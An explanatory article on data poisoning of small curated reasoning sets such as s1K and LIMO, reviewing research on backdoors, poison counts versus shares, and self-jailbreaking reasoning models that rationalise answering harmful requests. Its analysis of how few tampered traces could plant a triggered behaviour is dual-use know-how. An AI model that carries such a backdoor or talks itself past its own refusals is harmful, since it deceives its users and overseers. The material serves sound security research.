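# Poisoning Small Curated Reasoning Datasets

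## What are s1K and LIMO, and what does it mean to poison them?

A small curated reasoning set is a collection of about a thousand questions with worked solutions, which developers use to teach a language model to reason at length before it answers. Two well-known ones appeared in early 2025. s1K, from researchers at Stanford University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,000 examples. LIMO (short for "less is more"), from a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, originally had 817. At the time, developers usually used tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

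Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data so that a model trained on it learns something the attacker wants. In a dataset of a thousand examples, even a handful of bad ones is a noticeable fraction, which raises the question of how few would be enough.

In both datasets, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the solutions and the model in training (the student) learns to reproduce them, a process called distillation. Each solution has a reasoning trace, which is the written step-by-step thinking, and a final answer.

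### One example, and how a model learns from it

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a few of its training examples in full. One is a brain-teaser of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. Alice and Bob each flip a coin until it lands heads. Given that Bob needed more flips than Alice, how many flips did Alice make on average?

The teacher, a Gemini model from Google, begins its trace by writing X for Alice's number of flips and Y for Bob's. The chance that Alice stops at flip x is 1/2^x, and the chance that Bob is still going after flip x is also 1/2^x, so both happen together with probability (1/4)^x. Adding this up over all x gives 1/3, the chance that Bob needs more flips than Alice. Dividing by 1/3 gives the distribution of Alice's flips in just those cases, and its average is

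$$E[X \mid Y > X] = \sum_{x \ge 1} x \cdot 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^x = 3 \cdot \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

That is the right answer, but the trace continues. It reaches 4/3 again by considering the first pair of flips. Another attempt then drops a factor of one half and gets 2/3 for a probability it had earlier calculated as 1/3. The next line reads "Something is wrong here", and the calculation starts over. The answer part comes after all this and is a tidy write-up that ends in 4/3. The detours and self-corrections are much of what the student is supposed to learn.

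The student here is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters that already follows instructions and knows a good deal of mathematics. The training method is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model to reproduce given examples token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. For a question q and a solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the loss

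$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the student's weights. The sum runs over the trace and the answer but not the question. Since traces are usually much longer than answers, most of the terms come from the trace. And no term measures whether a line is true. The student gets the same push towards a wrong step as towards a right one, and this is the opening that a poisoner uses.

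Training processes the data in batches of 16 examples. For each batch, the software computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss and applies it, which is one gradient step. One pass over a thousand examples, called an epoch, takes 63 steps. Muennighoff and colleagues trained for five epochs, or 315 steps. Their other settings were ordinary, with the AdamW optimizer, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, and a learning rate that rises to 10⁻⁵ over the first 16 steps and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 GPU hours.

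One of their side experiments illustrates how literally the student copies. They limited training texts to 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of the examples before the end, so the student rarely saw a trace finish and an answer follow. On a set of competition problems, this student's traces averaged about 20,700 tokens and its accuracy was 30%. A student trained on complete examples averaged about 7,000 tokens per trace and reached 50% accuracy.

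### How the Stanford group chose its thousand

The starting pool held 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. Most of the rest came from competitions and exams in mathematics and science, but there were also law-school admission questions and 999 crossword puzzles. The group added two small sets of its own: 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability, and 23 brain-teasers like the coin puzzle. Gemini then wrote a trace and an answer for every question. The group removed questions that shared sequences of about eight words with the test problems, to keep the later tests fair.

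The first filter, for quality, removed questions on which the Gemini API had returned errors, leaving 54,116. It then removed questions with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581.

The next step filtered questions by difficulty. Two Qwen models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, tried every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with the reference solutions. This step removed any question that either model got right as too easy, leaving 24,496 questions.

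The last filter was for diversity. Claude sorted the questions into subject areas, such as geometry and astronomy. The selection program picked an area at random, drew one question from it, and repeated this until the set was full. Within each area, the draw favoured questions with long traces, on the theory that hard problems need more thinking. The program ranked the traces from longest to shortest and gave each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its rank. In an area with many questions, the longest remaining trace therefore had about a one-in-two chance of being drawn, and one of the three longest had about a seven-in-eight chance. So length, which the writer of a trace controls, strongly influenced which questions got in.

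The group chose 384 of the 1,000 examples directly from sources it already trusted and drew the other 616 through the lottery. The 384 were questions from AIME (a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students) and GPQA (a set of doctoral-level science questions) that Gemini had answered correctly, plus correctly solved problems from the MATH collection with traces of more than 5,600 tokens. The finished set covers about fifty subject areas and contains 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 4,700 per example.

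A later version of Claude judged only 53.6% of s1K's answers correct. Reference solutions existed, but the student trained on Gemini's answers instead. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept the wrong ones because they cared more about capturing the reasoning process than about correct solutions. If the 384 hand-picked examples were all correct, then only about 152 of the 616 drawn at random were, or one in four. This figure is rough, because the group used different versions of Claude for selection and for the final count. A low rate is to be expected, since the selection procedure threw out every question a smaller model could solve.

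A correct conclusion does not guarantee sound reasoning either. One printed example, from the Stanford qualifying exams, is to prove that two sequences of estimates converge to the same limit. The trace shows that each limit can be obtained from a third estimate, based on more information, by averaging out some of that information. It then concludes that both limits equal the third estimate, which does not follow. The student model trained on this invalid proof of a true statement five times.

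s1K-1.1 followed a week after the first release. It has the same 1,000 questions, but with new traces and answers from R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The grader judged 63.0% of these answers correct. The questions and the training procedure stayed the same, so comparing the two versions shows how much the solutions matter. On the 2025 edition of AIME, the model trained on the Gemini solutions scored 26.7%, and the model trained on the R1 solutions scored 50.0%.

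### LIMO's route to 800

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only mathematics problems and started from a far larger pool, tens of millions of problems from public collections and from Chinese school and university exams. They first removed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve within four attempts. A stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then tried each remaining problem 32 times. They kept the 2,125 problems that it solved one to three times, which selected for questions at the very edge of what such a model can do.

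The group sampled several solutions to each question from each of three teachers: R1, the same distilled Qwen, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The authors read the results together, agreed on what a good trace looks like, and devised a score based on their impressions. Length counts for 30% of the score, checking words such as "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" for 25%, with the word counts adjusted for length. They kept the best-scoring solution to each question, and the 800 highest-scoring pairs became the dataset. Ye and colleagues also name accuracy among their criteria for solutions, but the score is based only on length and word counts, so it would rate a wrong argument as highly as an equally fluent correct one.

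The release page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), offers both the original 817 examples and the revised set of 800 that replaced them on 30 July 2025. "LIMO" can therefore mean either dataset, and a result on one may not hold exactly for the other.

| | s1K | s1K-1.1 | LIMO (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Teacher | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | R1, a distilled Qwen, QwQ-32B |
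| Passes over the data | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Gradient steps | 315 | 315 | just under 200 |
| Student's score on AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |

All three students in the table started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Before the extra training, that model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 according to the s1 paper and 16.5% according to LIMO. The exam has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, so small gaps mean little, but noise can't plausibly explain gains this large. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had scored 44.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their student's score from 50.0% to 56.7% with budget forcing, a technique used while the model is answering. Whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop and adds the word "Wait". These results are from early 2025, and by late 2026 the leading models have largely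 solved tests of this kind.

### Poisoning such a set

A poisoner changes only the data. Whoever downloads the set and fine-tunes a model on it unknowingly carries out the rest of the attack. There is a long literature on such attacks, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US standards agency NIST, gives a taxonomy and terminology of attacks and defences. Only a few of those terms are needed to discuss small reasoning sets.

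A tampered trace is a reasoning trace that an attacker has altered or supplied. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the set, and the poison share is that number divided by the size of the set. Exposures are the poison count multiplied by the number of passes that training makes over the data. Two datasets can have the same poison count and similar poison shares but very different exposures. Ten tampered traces in s1K are a share of 1% and, over five passes, 50 exposures. In the revised LIMO, ten are a share of 1.25% and, over 15 passes, 150 exposures. A claim that "ten examples were enough" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the set and the number of passes.

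Clean-label poisoning changes only the reasoning trace, leaving the question and the correct final answer untouched. The coin puzzle would still end in 4/3, so anyone who checked only the answer would find nothing wrong. The name comes from image classification, where a poisoned picture keeps its correct label. The term fits s1K a little awkwardly, because about 464 of its examples have no correct answer to preserve. An attacker who spoils an answer in s1K adds one more wrong answer to a set that already has hundreds.

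An attacker's crudest aim is to make the student worse in general. This is also the easiest kind of damage to notice, because scores would fall across the board and almost everyone who trains a reasoning model runs benchmarks on it. s1K is some evidence that a few spoiled answers would not be enough, since nearly half its answers are wrong and its student still improved a great deal. Bad training data can do harm even without an attacker. When Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. But that dataset was far larger than s1K, and unintentional mistakes may be a poor guide to what deliberately harmful traces could do.

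A more selective attacker wants a chosen behaviour on one topic, such as a false claim or a slanted recommendation. The student stays competent elsewhere, so overall scores barely move. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of test prompts meant to elicit the behaviour that do so. A proper test also includes prompts on other subjects, to see whether the behaviour appears there too. The dataset's mix of subjects could matter here. s1K has 109 geometry questions but only 18 in computer science, so ten tampered computer science traces would be a majority in that subject but only 1% of the dataset.

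The third possibility is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a rare word or phrase that ordinary users would rarely type. Without it, the student should act like any other. Here the attack success rate is measured only on prompts that contain the trigger, and a second measurement, on prompts without it, shows how well the behaviour stays hidden. Ordinary benchmarks don't help find a backdoor. The three tests in the main s1 evaluation have 728 questions in total, and a backdoored student could do as well as a clean one on every question that lacks the trigger.

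## Why can a thousand examples change how a model reasons?

A thousand worked solutions can hardly contain much mathematics that is new to a model with 32 billion parameters. The usual explanation of their effect is elicitation, meaning that the model already has the knowledge and the examples get it to use that knowledge at length. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student model was exposed to a great deal of reasoning in the trillions of tokens of its pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text), and that s1K only activated an existing ability. They compare this to LIMA, an earlier project in which about a thousand examples were enough to make a language model follow users' preferences.

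Ye and colleagues propose the LIMO hypothesis, that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning if pretraining covered the subject thoroughly and the examples lay out the problem-solving process in explicit steps that the model can use as templates. The number of examples a model needs would then depend on what it already knows and how good the templates are, rather than on the difficulty of the task.

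The training loss gives a more mechanical reason why a little data can go a long way. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, work out how hard each token pushes on the student. If the student gives probability pᵢ to each possible next token i, and the teacher wrote token y, the gradient with respect to the student's raw scores has the squared length

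$$\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y .$$

The training loss on a token is near zero when the student already gave the teacher's token a probability close to 1, and large when that probability was low. So training mostly changes the student where its predictions differ from the teacher's text. In a teacher's reasoning traces, many of these low-probability tokens are self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

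### Testing the base model's part

Ye and colleagues tested their first condition by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as their usual student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but was pretrained on poorer mathematical and programming data. After training, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the newer one scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The newer model had started at 16.5% on AIME and gained about 40 points, whereas the older model gained at most 10, so the newer model's head start doesn't fully explain the gap.

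Other work supports this. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that models whose pretraining included reasoning data gained the most from later fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen3 models of different sizes on the same 20,480 mathematics traces. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved on mathematics, code and science, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse. The smallest model's traces also stayed long, so it seems to have learned to imitate the length of the training traces but not their reasoning.

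### Does it matter which thousand?

The second condition is that the examples are well chosen. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection, s1K, by training the same student on other sets from their pool of 59,000 examples. The student scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on s1K, 36.7% with a thousand random examples, and 26.7% with a thousand spread evenly over subjects, the same as before this training. Training on the whole pool raised the score to 53.3%, but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7.

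AIME has so few problems that the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from s1K runs from −40 to −10 points for the evenly spread set, so that set is clearly worse. The interval runs from −36.7 to 0 for the thousand examples with the longest traces. For the full pool it runs from −13.3 to +20, so the full pool could be a good deal better or worse than s1K.

The choice made much less difference on the other two tests. All five students scored between 90.4% and 93.0% on MATH500, up from 84.0% before training. On GPQA they scored between 52.0% and 59.6%, up from 49.0%, and the student trained on the longest traces scored highest. Every interval on GPQA includes zero. It seems that the student could have learned most of what it did for these two tests from almost any thousand of Gemini's traces, and that careful selection helped mainly on the hardest problems.

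Ye and colleagues found that how the traces are written also matters. For 500 of their questions, they sorted the available solutions into five quality levels based on how well each was organised, explained and checked. The student trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. In another experiment, R1 wrote all the solutions and only the questions changed. Moving from easy problems to past AIME problems added 16 points.

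### Twenty examples or two million

Far fewer than a thousand examples can be enough. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model without instruction training, on 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. It then solved 17.1% of 256 recent competition problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger mathematics model that doesn't reason at length, solved 11.7%. With 50 traces, the fine-tuned model reached 19.3%. After the same training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions did no better than the 72-billion-parameter model, which again suggests that the base model must already have much of the ability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which ten examples were enough.

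Du and colleagues also have results that fit the elicitation explanation less well. They asked former competition mathematicians to solve the same 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail, then revised the solutions through four versions. Models trained on these solutions scored between 3.9% and 5.5%. Training on nearly 5,000 solutions from a model that doesn't reason at length gave about 11.5%, and having a model add self-checks to them hardly helped. Putting the 20 good traces into the prompt gave only 5.4%. If a model needed only a clear demonstration to use an ability it already had, careful human solutions should work. Something about traces written by reasoning models makes them better teaching material, but nobody has identified what it is.

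Twenty examples also provided more training than the number suggests, because each of the 50 gradient steps in this experiment used the whole dataset, so the student saw every trace 50 times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared many passes over a few examples with one pass over many, keeping the total at 51,200 gradient steps with one example per step. Olmo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, did 12 to 26 percentage points better on AIME and GPQA after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. Part of the gain came because the model learned to end its outputs. It finished 24% of them after a single pass and 89% after 32 passes.

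The gains levelled off once the student had memorised its training data, meaning that its top prediction for the next token almost always matched the teacher's. For Olmo3 that happened after 16 to 32 passes through the data. Kopiczko and colleagues have no explanation for why memorising goes together with better reasoning on new problems. A student that has memorised a small poisoned dataset has also memorised the tampered traces in it.

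More data can still help. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with 800,000 examples, and that model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The student trained on s1K-1.1, also with R1 as its teacher, scored 56.7%. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, a model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over 2,500 examples, 48.0% after one pass over 20,000, and 66.0% after eight passes over the 20,000. Some developers use far larger sets, and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a series that grows from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million. But when Ye and colleagues trained their usual student on OpenThoughts-114k, which has 114,000 traces by R1, it averaged 58.3% over ten benchmarks, against 72.8% for LIMO. On balance, a small set seems to give a capable base model most of the improvement, and a large one of good quality can add more.

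### What the student learns from a trace

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces in various ways to see which parts matter. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics solutions with correct answers, written by QwQ-32B-Preview. For each kind of damage, they then trained a fresh copy of the model on the altered traces. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests (MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench).

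| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20% of digits), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 62.3 (20% of them), 65.9 (50%), 63.0 (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33% of steps), 57.2 (67%), 56.1 (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33% of steps), 53.5 (67%), 49.5 (100%) |
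| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 (33% of steps), 52.0 (67%), 44.5 (100%) |

Li and colleagues give the untrained model's average as 56.7, but their four scores for it (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2. The difference matters a little because, at 54.2, the untrained model scores slightly below a student trained on fully shuffled traces instead of slightly above it.

Breaking the connection between steps did much more harm than errors within the steps, which did little. In the last three rows, the final write-up of each solution stayed intact, so the student still saw a complete and correct explanation. When all the thinking steps were deleted, the student saw only that explanation and did worse than with no training. Students copied the damage quite closely. After training on shuffled traces, they began over 92% of responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively",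 before there was anything to reconsider.

The digits row has an odd drop, from 62.0 at 70% to 2.7 at 100%, probably because random errors cancel out. Suppose we replace 70% of the training digits with random digits from 0 to 9. The right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong one with probability 0.07, so the student's best guess is still the right digit. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student can't learn which is right. If this is correct, we can infer little from the result about a poisoner, whose errors would all push the student in the same direction.

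When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the steps in every trace in the set, the model's score fell by only 2.6 points. Kopiczko and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller set. They trained Olmo3 for 16 passes on 400 traces that all ended in wrong answers, and it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 37.3% with 400 traces that ended in correct ones. They suggest that the failed attempts came from harder problems and were useful practice. A few bad traces among a thousand are therefore very unlikely to greatly reduce a student model's general ability. To do that, an attacker would probably have to disrupt the structure of most of the traces.

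### Teachers who spoil their own traces

A company that shows its model's reasoning to customers may not want competitors to train on it. Some researchers are working on "antidistillation" methods, which alter the reasoning traces so that people can still read them but models trained on them learn less. The company controls every trace, while someone poisoning a shared dataset normally does not.

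*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) presents TARS, a method that finds "thought anchors", sentences that the teacher model's attention keeps returning to in the rest of the trace. It then deletes between 5 and 30 sentences per trace, starting with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. The problem statement and final answer stay, so the teacher's accuracy does not change. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, students with 1 and 3 billion parameters learned less from the altered traces on the MATH problems. Hartman and colleagues compared these results with random deletions and attributed the damage to the loss of the anchors rather than the loss of text in general.

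However, the deletions barely affected one of the three students on MATH, perhaps because it was so weak to begin with, and they didn't hurt any of the three on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Deleting more sentences also made the changes easier to notice. A language model that rated the traces for coherence and fluency gave the originals 4.62 out of 5, those with up to 5 sentences missing 4.34, and those with up to 30 missing 2.56.

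Ding and colleagues used a gentler rewrite on a larger student. They removed the self-talk and moved each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that leads to it. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on AIME 2024 instead of 54.2%. Li and colleagues had found that deleting the "wait" sentences alone lowered scores by about three points on average, so the change of order may well account for much of the drop. The method was designed to hinder learning and was applied to every trace, but it lowered the score by only about seven points. An attacker who can change only ten traces would probably do little general damage this way.

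### Effects outside mathematics

For a chosen behaviour on a particular topic, however, the question is how far a small reasoning set changes a model's behaviour on topics outside the set. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 traces about a single arithmetic game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, from 37.5% to 43.8% on a programming test, and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA. The game has almost no subject matter, so the model presumably carried over the habit of trying things, checking and backing up.

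Training on reasoning traces can also make a model worse. After Li and colleagues trained their student on 17,000 traces from R1, its score on grade-school mathematics in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7%, though general knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. The effect on safety is much larger. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to a range of open reasoning models and to the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions, which included students trained on s1K-1.1, did so between 60% and 95% of the time. The test was fairly strict, since it counted answers as harmful from a low threshold on a five-point scale, and it limited the models' thinking to 500 tokens. Even so, the change is far too large for the scoring to explain.

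When asked directly, the models still classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. But in many cases their reasoning produced an excuse for helping, such as supposing that a question about stealing credit card data came from a security professional. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They searched the s1K-1.1 training data for typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and did not find them, so the student had not copied the excuses from its examples.

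Ren and colleagues have evidence that the traces, not the mathematics, are responsible. They trained one copy of a model on full solutions and another on the same solutions with the traces removed. The copy trained with traces became much more willing to answer harmful requests, while the other became only somewhat more willing. Excuses of this kind appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them, and 6.3% before any training. They guess that the model learns to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including refusals.

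Yong and Bach's remedy is the most relevant result here for poisoning. STAR-1 contains a thousand examples of a model reasoning about whether to answer a risky request, using AI companies' usage policies. Yong and Bach added 50 of them, picked at random, to s1K-1.1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the mixture with the usual s1 settings. The student refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the trace, but the student refused anyway.

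Those 50 examples were under 5% of the training set, and five passes over them amounted to 250 training presentations. They determined how the student behaved on a subject the other thousand examples didn't cover, without changing its test scores, which is what a selective attacker would want. The comparison may make the attack look easier than it is, because the original Qwen model already refused such requests and the 50 examples only had to restore that behavior. Teaching a student something it has never done could take more examples.

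## Is it the number of poisoned examples that matters, or their share?

The 50 safety examples that Yong and Bach added to s1K-1.1 made up just under 5% of the training data. If their effect depended on that share, the same effect would take nearly 5,000 examples in a set of 100,000, but if it depended on the count, 50 would still be enough. Suppose instead that an attack works with 0.1% of a very large dataset. A single example would then be enough to poison s1K if the share matters, but s1K would be no easier to poison than the large dataset if the count matters.

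Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that an attack's success depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

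### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The group pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the smallest had 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The group inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's text. It also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. It ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

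The poisoned documents trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. According to Anthropic, the group chose this backdoor partly because it can be measured during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured only after further training.

The group measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The models continued 300 ordinary text openings, once with the trigger and once without, and the group compared the perplexity of the two outputs. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

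With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller than for the smallest.

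The number of poisoned documents needed was near-constant across model sizes, though bigger models seem to need slightly fewer, if anything. In Anthropic's published curves, the smallest model reached an increase of about 240 with 250 documents, while the two largest reached 400 to 500. The two largest began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250.

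The main comparison changes model size and dataset size together. Larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out a real dilution effect from their larger datasets. The runs with half and double the text help because they vary the data while keeping the model the same. Over that fourfold range, the 600-million-parameter model picked up the backdoor at about the same number of poisoned documents. But that range is much smaller than the 20-fold range in the main comparison, and the fine-tuning experiments are a better test.

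### Density, order and later clean training

To use less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its halfway point. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, so they could measure the attack's success rate directly. They varied the poison share between 0.1% and 5% over 300 gradient steps. The success rate again depended almost entirely on how many poisoned texts the model had already trained on.

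The density of poisoned texts in a batch made some difference. When they filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the attack took more of them to work. The group hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. With 1,024 texts in a batch, a thousand poisoned texts last for about ten steps at the lower density and only two at the higher one. Each step follows the average gradient of its batch, and five hundred similar texts move that average in much the same direction as one hundred.

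Another experiment fits this idea. The group took checkpoints from early, halfway and near the end of Pythia's training and trained each on batches containing only poisoned texts. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Those four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, but amounted to only four training steps.

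This kind of crowding would hardly occur in a small reasoning set. If ten tampered traces were shuffled at random into s1K, their 50 exposures would fall in about 47 different gradient steps. In the revised LIMO, which uses larger batches, the same ten traces would have 150 exposures, falling in roughly 106 different steps.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been arranged, but with only three cases the group did not try to explain the pattern. In another run, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model had sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger but soon stopped, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

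### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The fine-tuning experiments are the closest to reasoning sets in size and method. The first model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, and the backdoor made it comply when the trigger was present. The datasets had 1,000 to 100,000 examples, most of them harmless instructions. The rest were harmful requests, half with the trigger and a compliant answer, and half with no trigger and a refusal. The group trained the model for one pass over the data and ran every setting five times.

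When the poisoned examples were spread randomly through the data, using a hundred times as many clean examples hardly changed the attack success rate. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. It did worse on general benchmarks than the original model, but a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data without poison did even worse, so the poison did not cause the drop.

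The group also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the backdoor that switches the model's output to German. They trained on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, again for one pass. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The harmful-compliance backdoor followed the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo but needed more poisoned examples than in Llama. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why, because the company doesn't publish how its service trains models.

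The learning rate mattered far more than dataset size. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

The order of the training examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when poisoned and clean examples were randomly mixed, which is the realistic case because developers normally shuffle their training data. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples after them mostly erased the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came last, 100 were enough but 20 were not, even though 20 could work at the start. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

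To summarise the trend, the group used a program that searches for simple formulas that fit the data. For Llama it found

$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where S is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and k the poison count. Solving for k gives the count needed for a chosen success rate:

$$k = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/S)}{\ln(1/0.86)} .$$

The dataset size appears only inside a double logarithm, which grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k by about 3.4, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar form, S = (2/n)^(0.9^k), and the same increase in dataset size raises k by about five.

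| Size of training set | Share that 50 examples make up | Count for 80% success, Llama formula | Count for 80% success, GPT-3.5 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 30 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 32 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 34 | 37 |

The counts predicted by the formulas aren't very reliable. The GPT-3.5 formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. The Llama formula can't predict a success rate above 86%, although one Llama model reached 96%. The group also warns that slightly different data could have produced different formulas. But the weak dependence on dataset size also appears in the measurements, so that finding doesn't rely on the formulas.

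The group also acknowledges that it tested only simple behaviours, that a more complex one might need more data, and that it did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. It did try a simplified version, training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. None of the experiments used reasoning traces, so they leave open whether altered reasoning teaches a behaviour as efficiently as an altered answer.

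### Where the constant count breaks down

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these limits with a harder behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They used a generous measure, counting a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command.

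Even so, 250 poisoned documents gave a rate of 0% at every model size, and 2,500 gave at most 1.4%. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 93% with one kind of trigger and only 11% with another.

Three of their runs used 50,000 poisoned documents with the same kind of trigger, but differed in model and amount of text. The success rate was 0.6% at a poison share of 0.07%, 20.8% at 0.025%, and 0.8% at 0.01%. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share alone would explain these results. But each figure comes from a single training run, and in the main experiments the rate often differed several-fold between runs that differed only in random seed.

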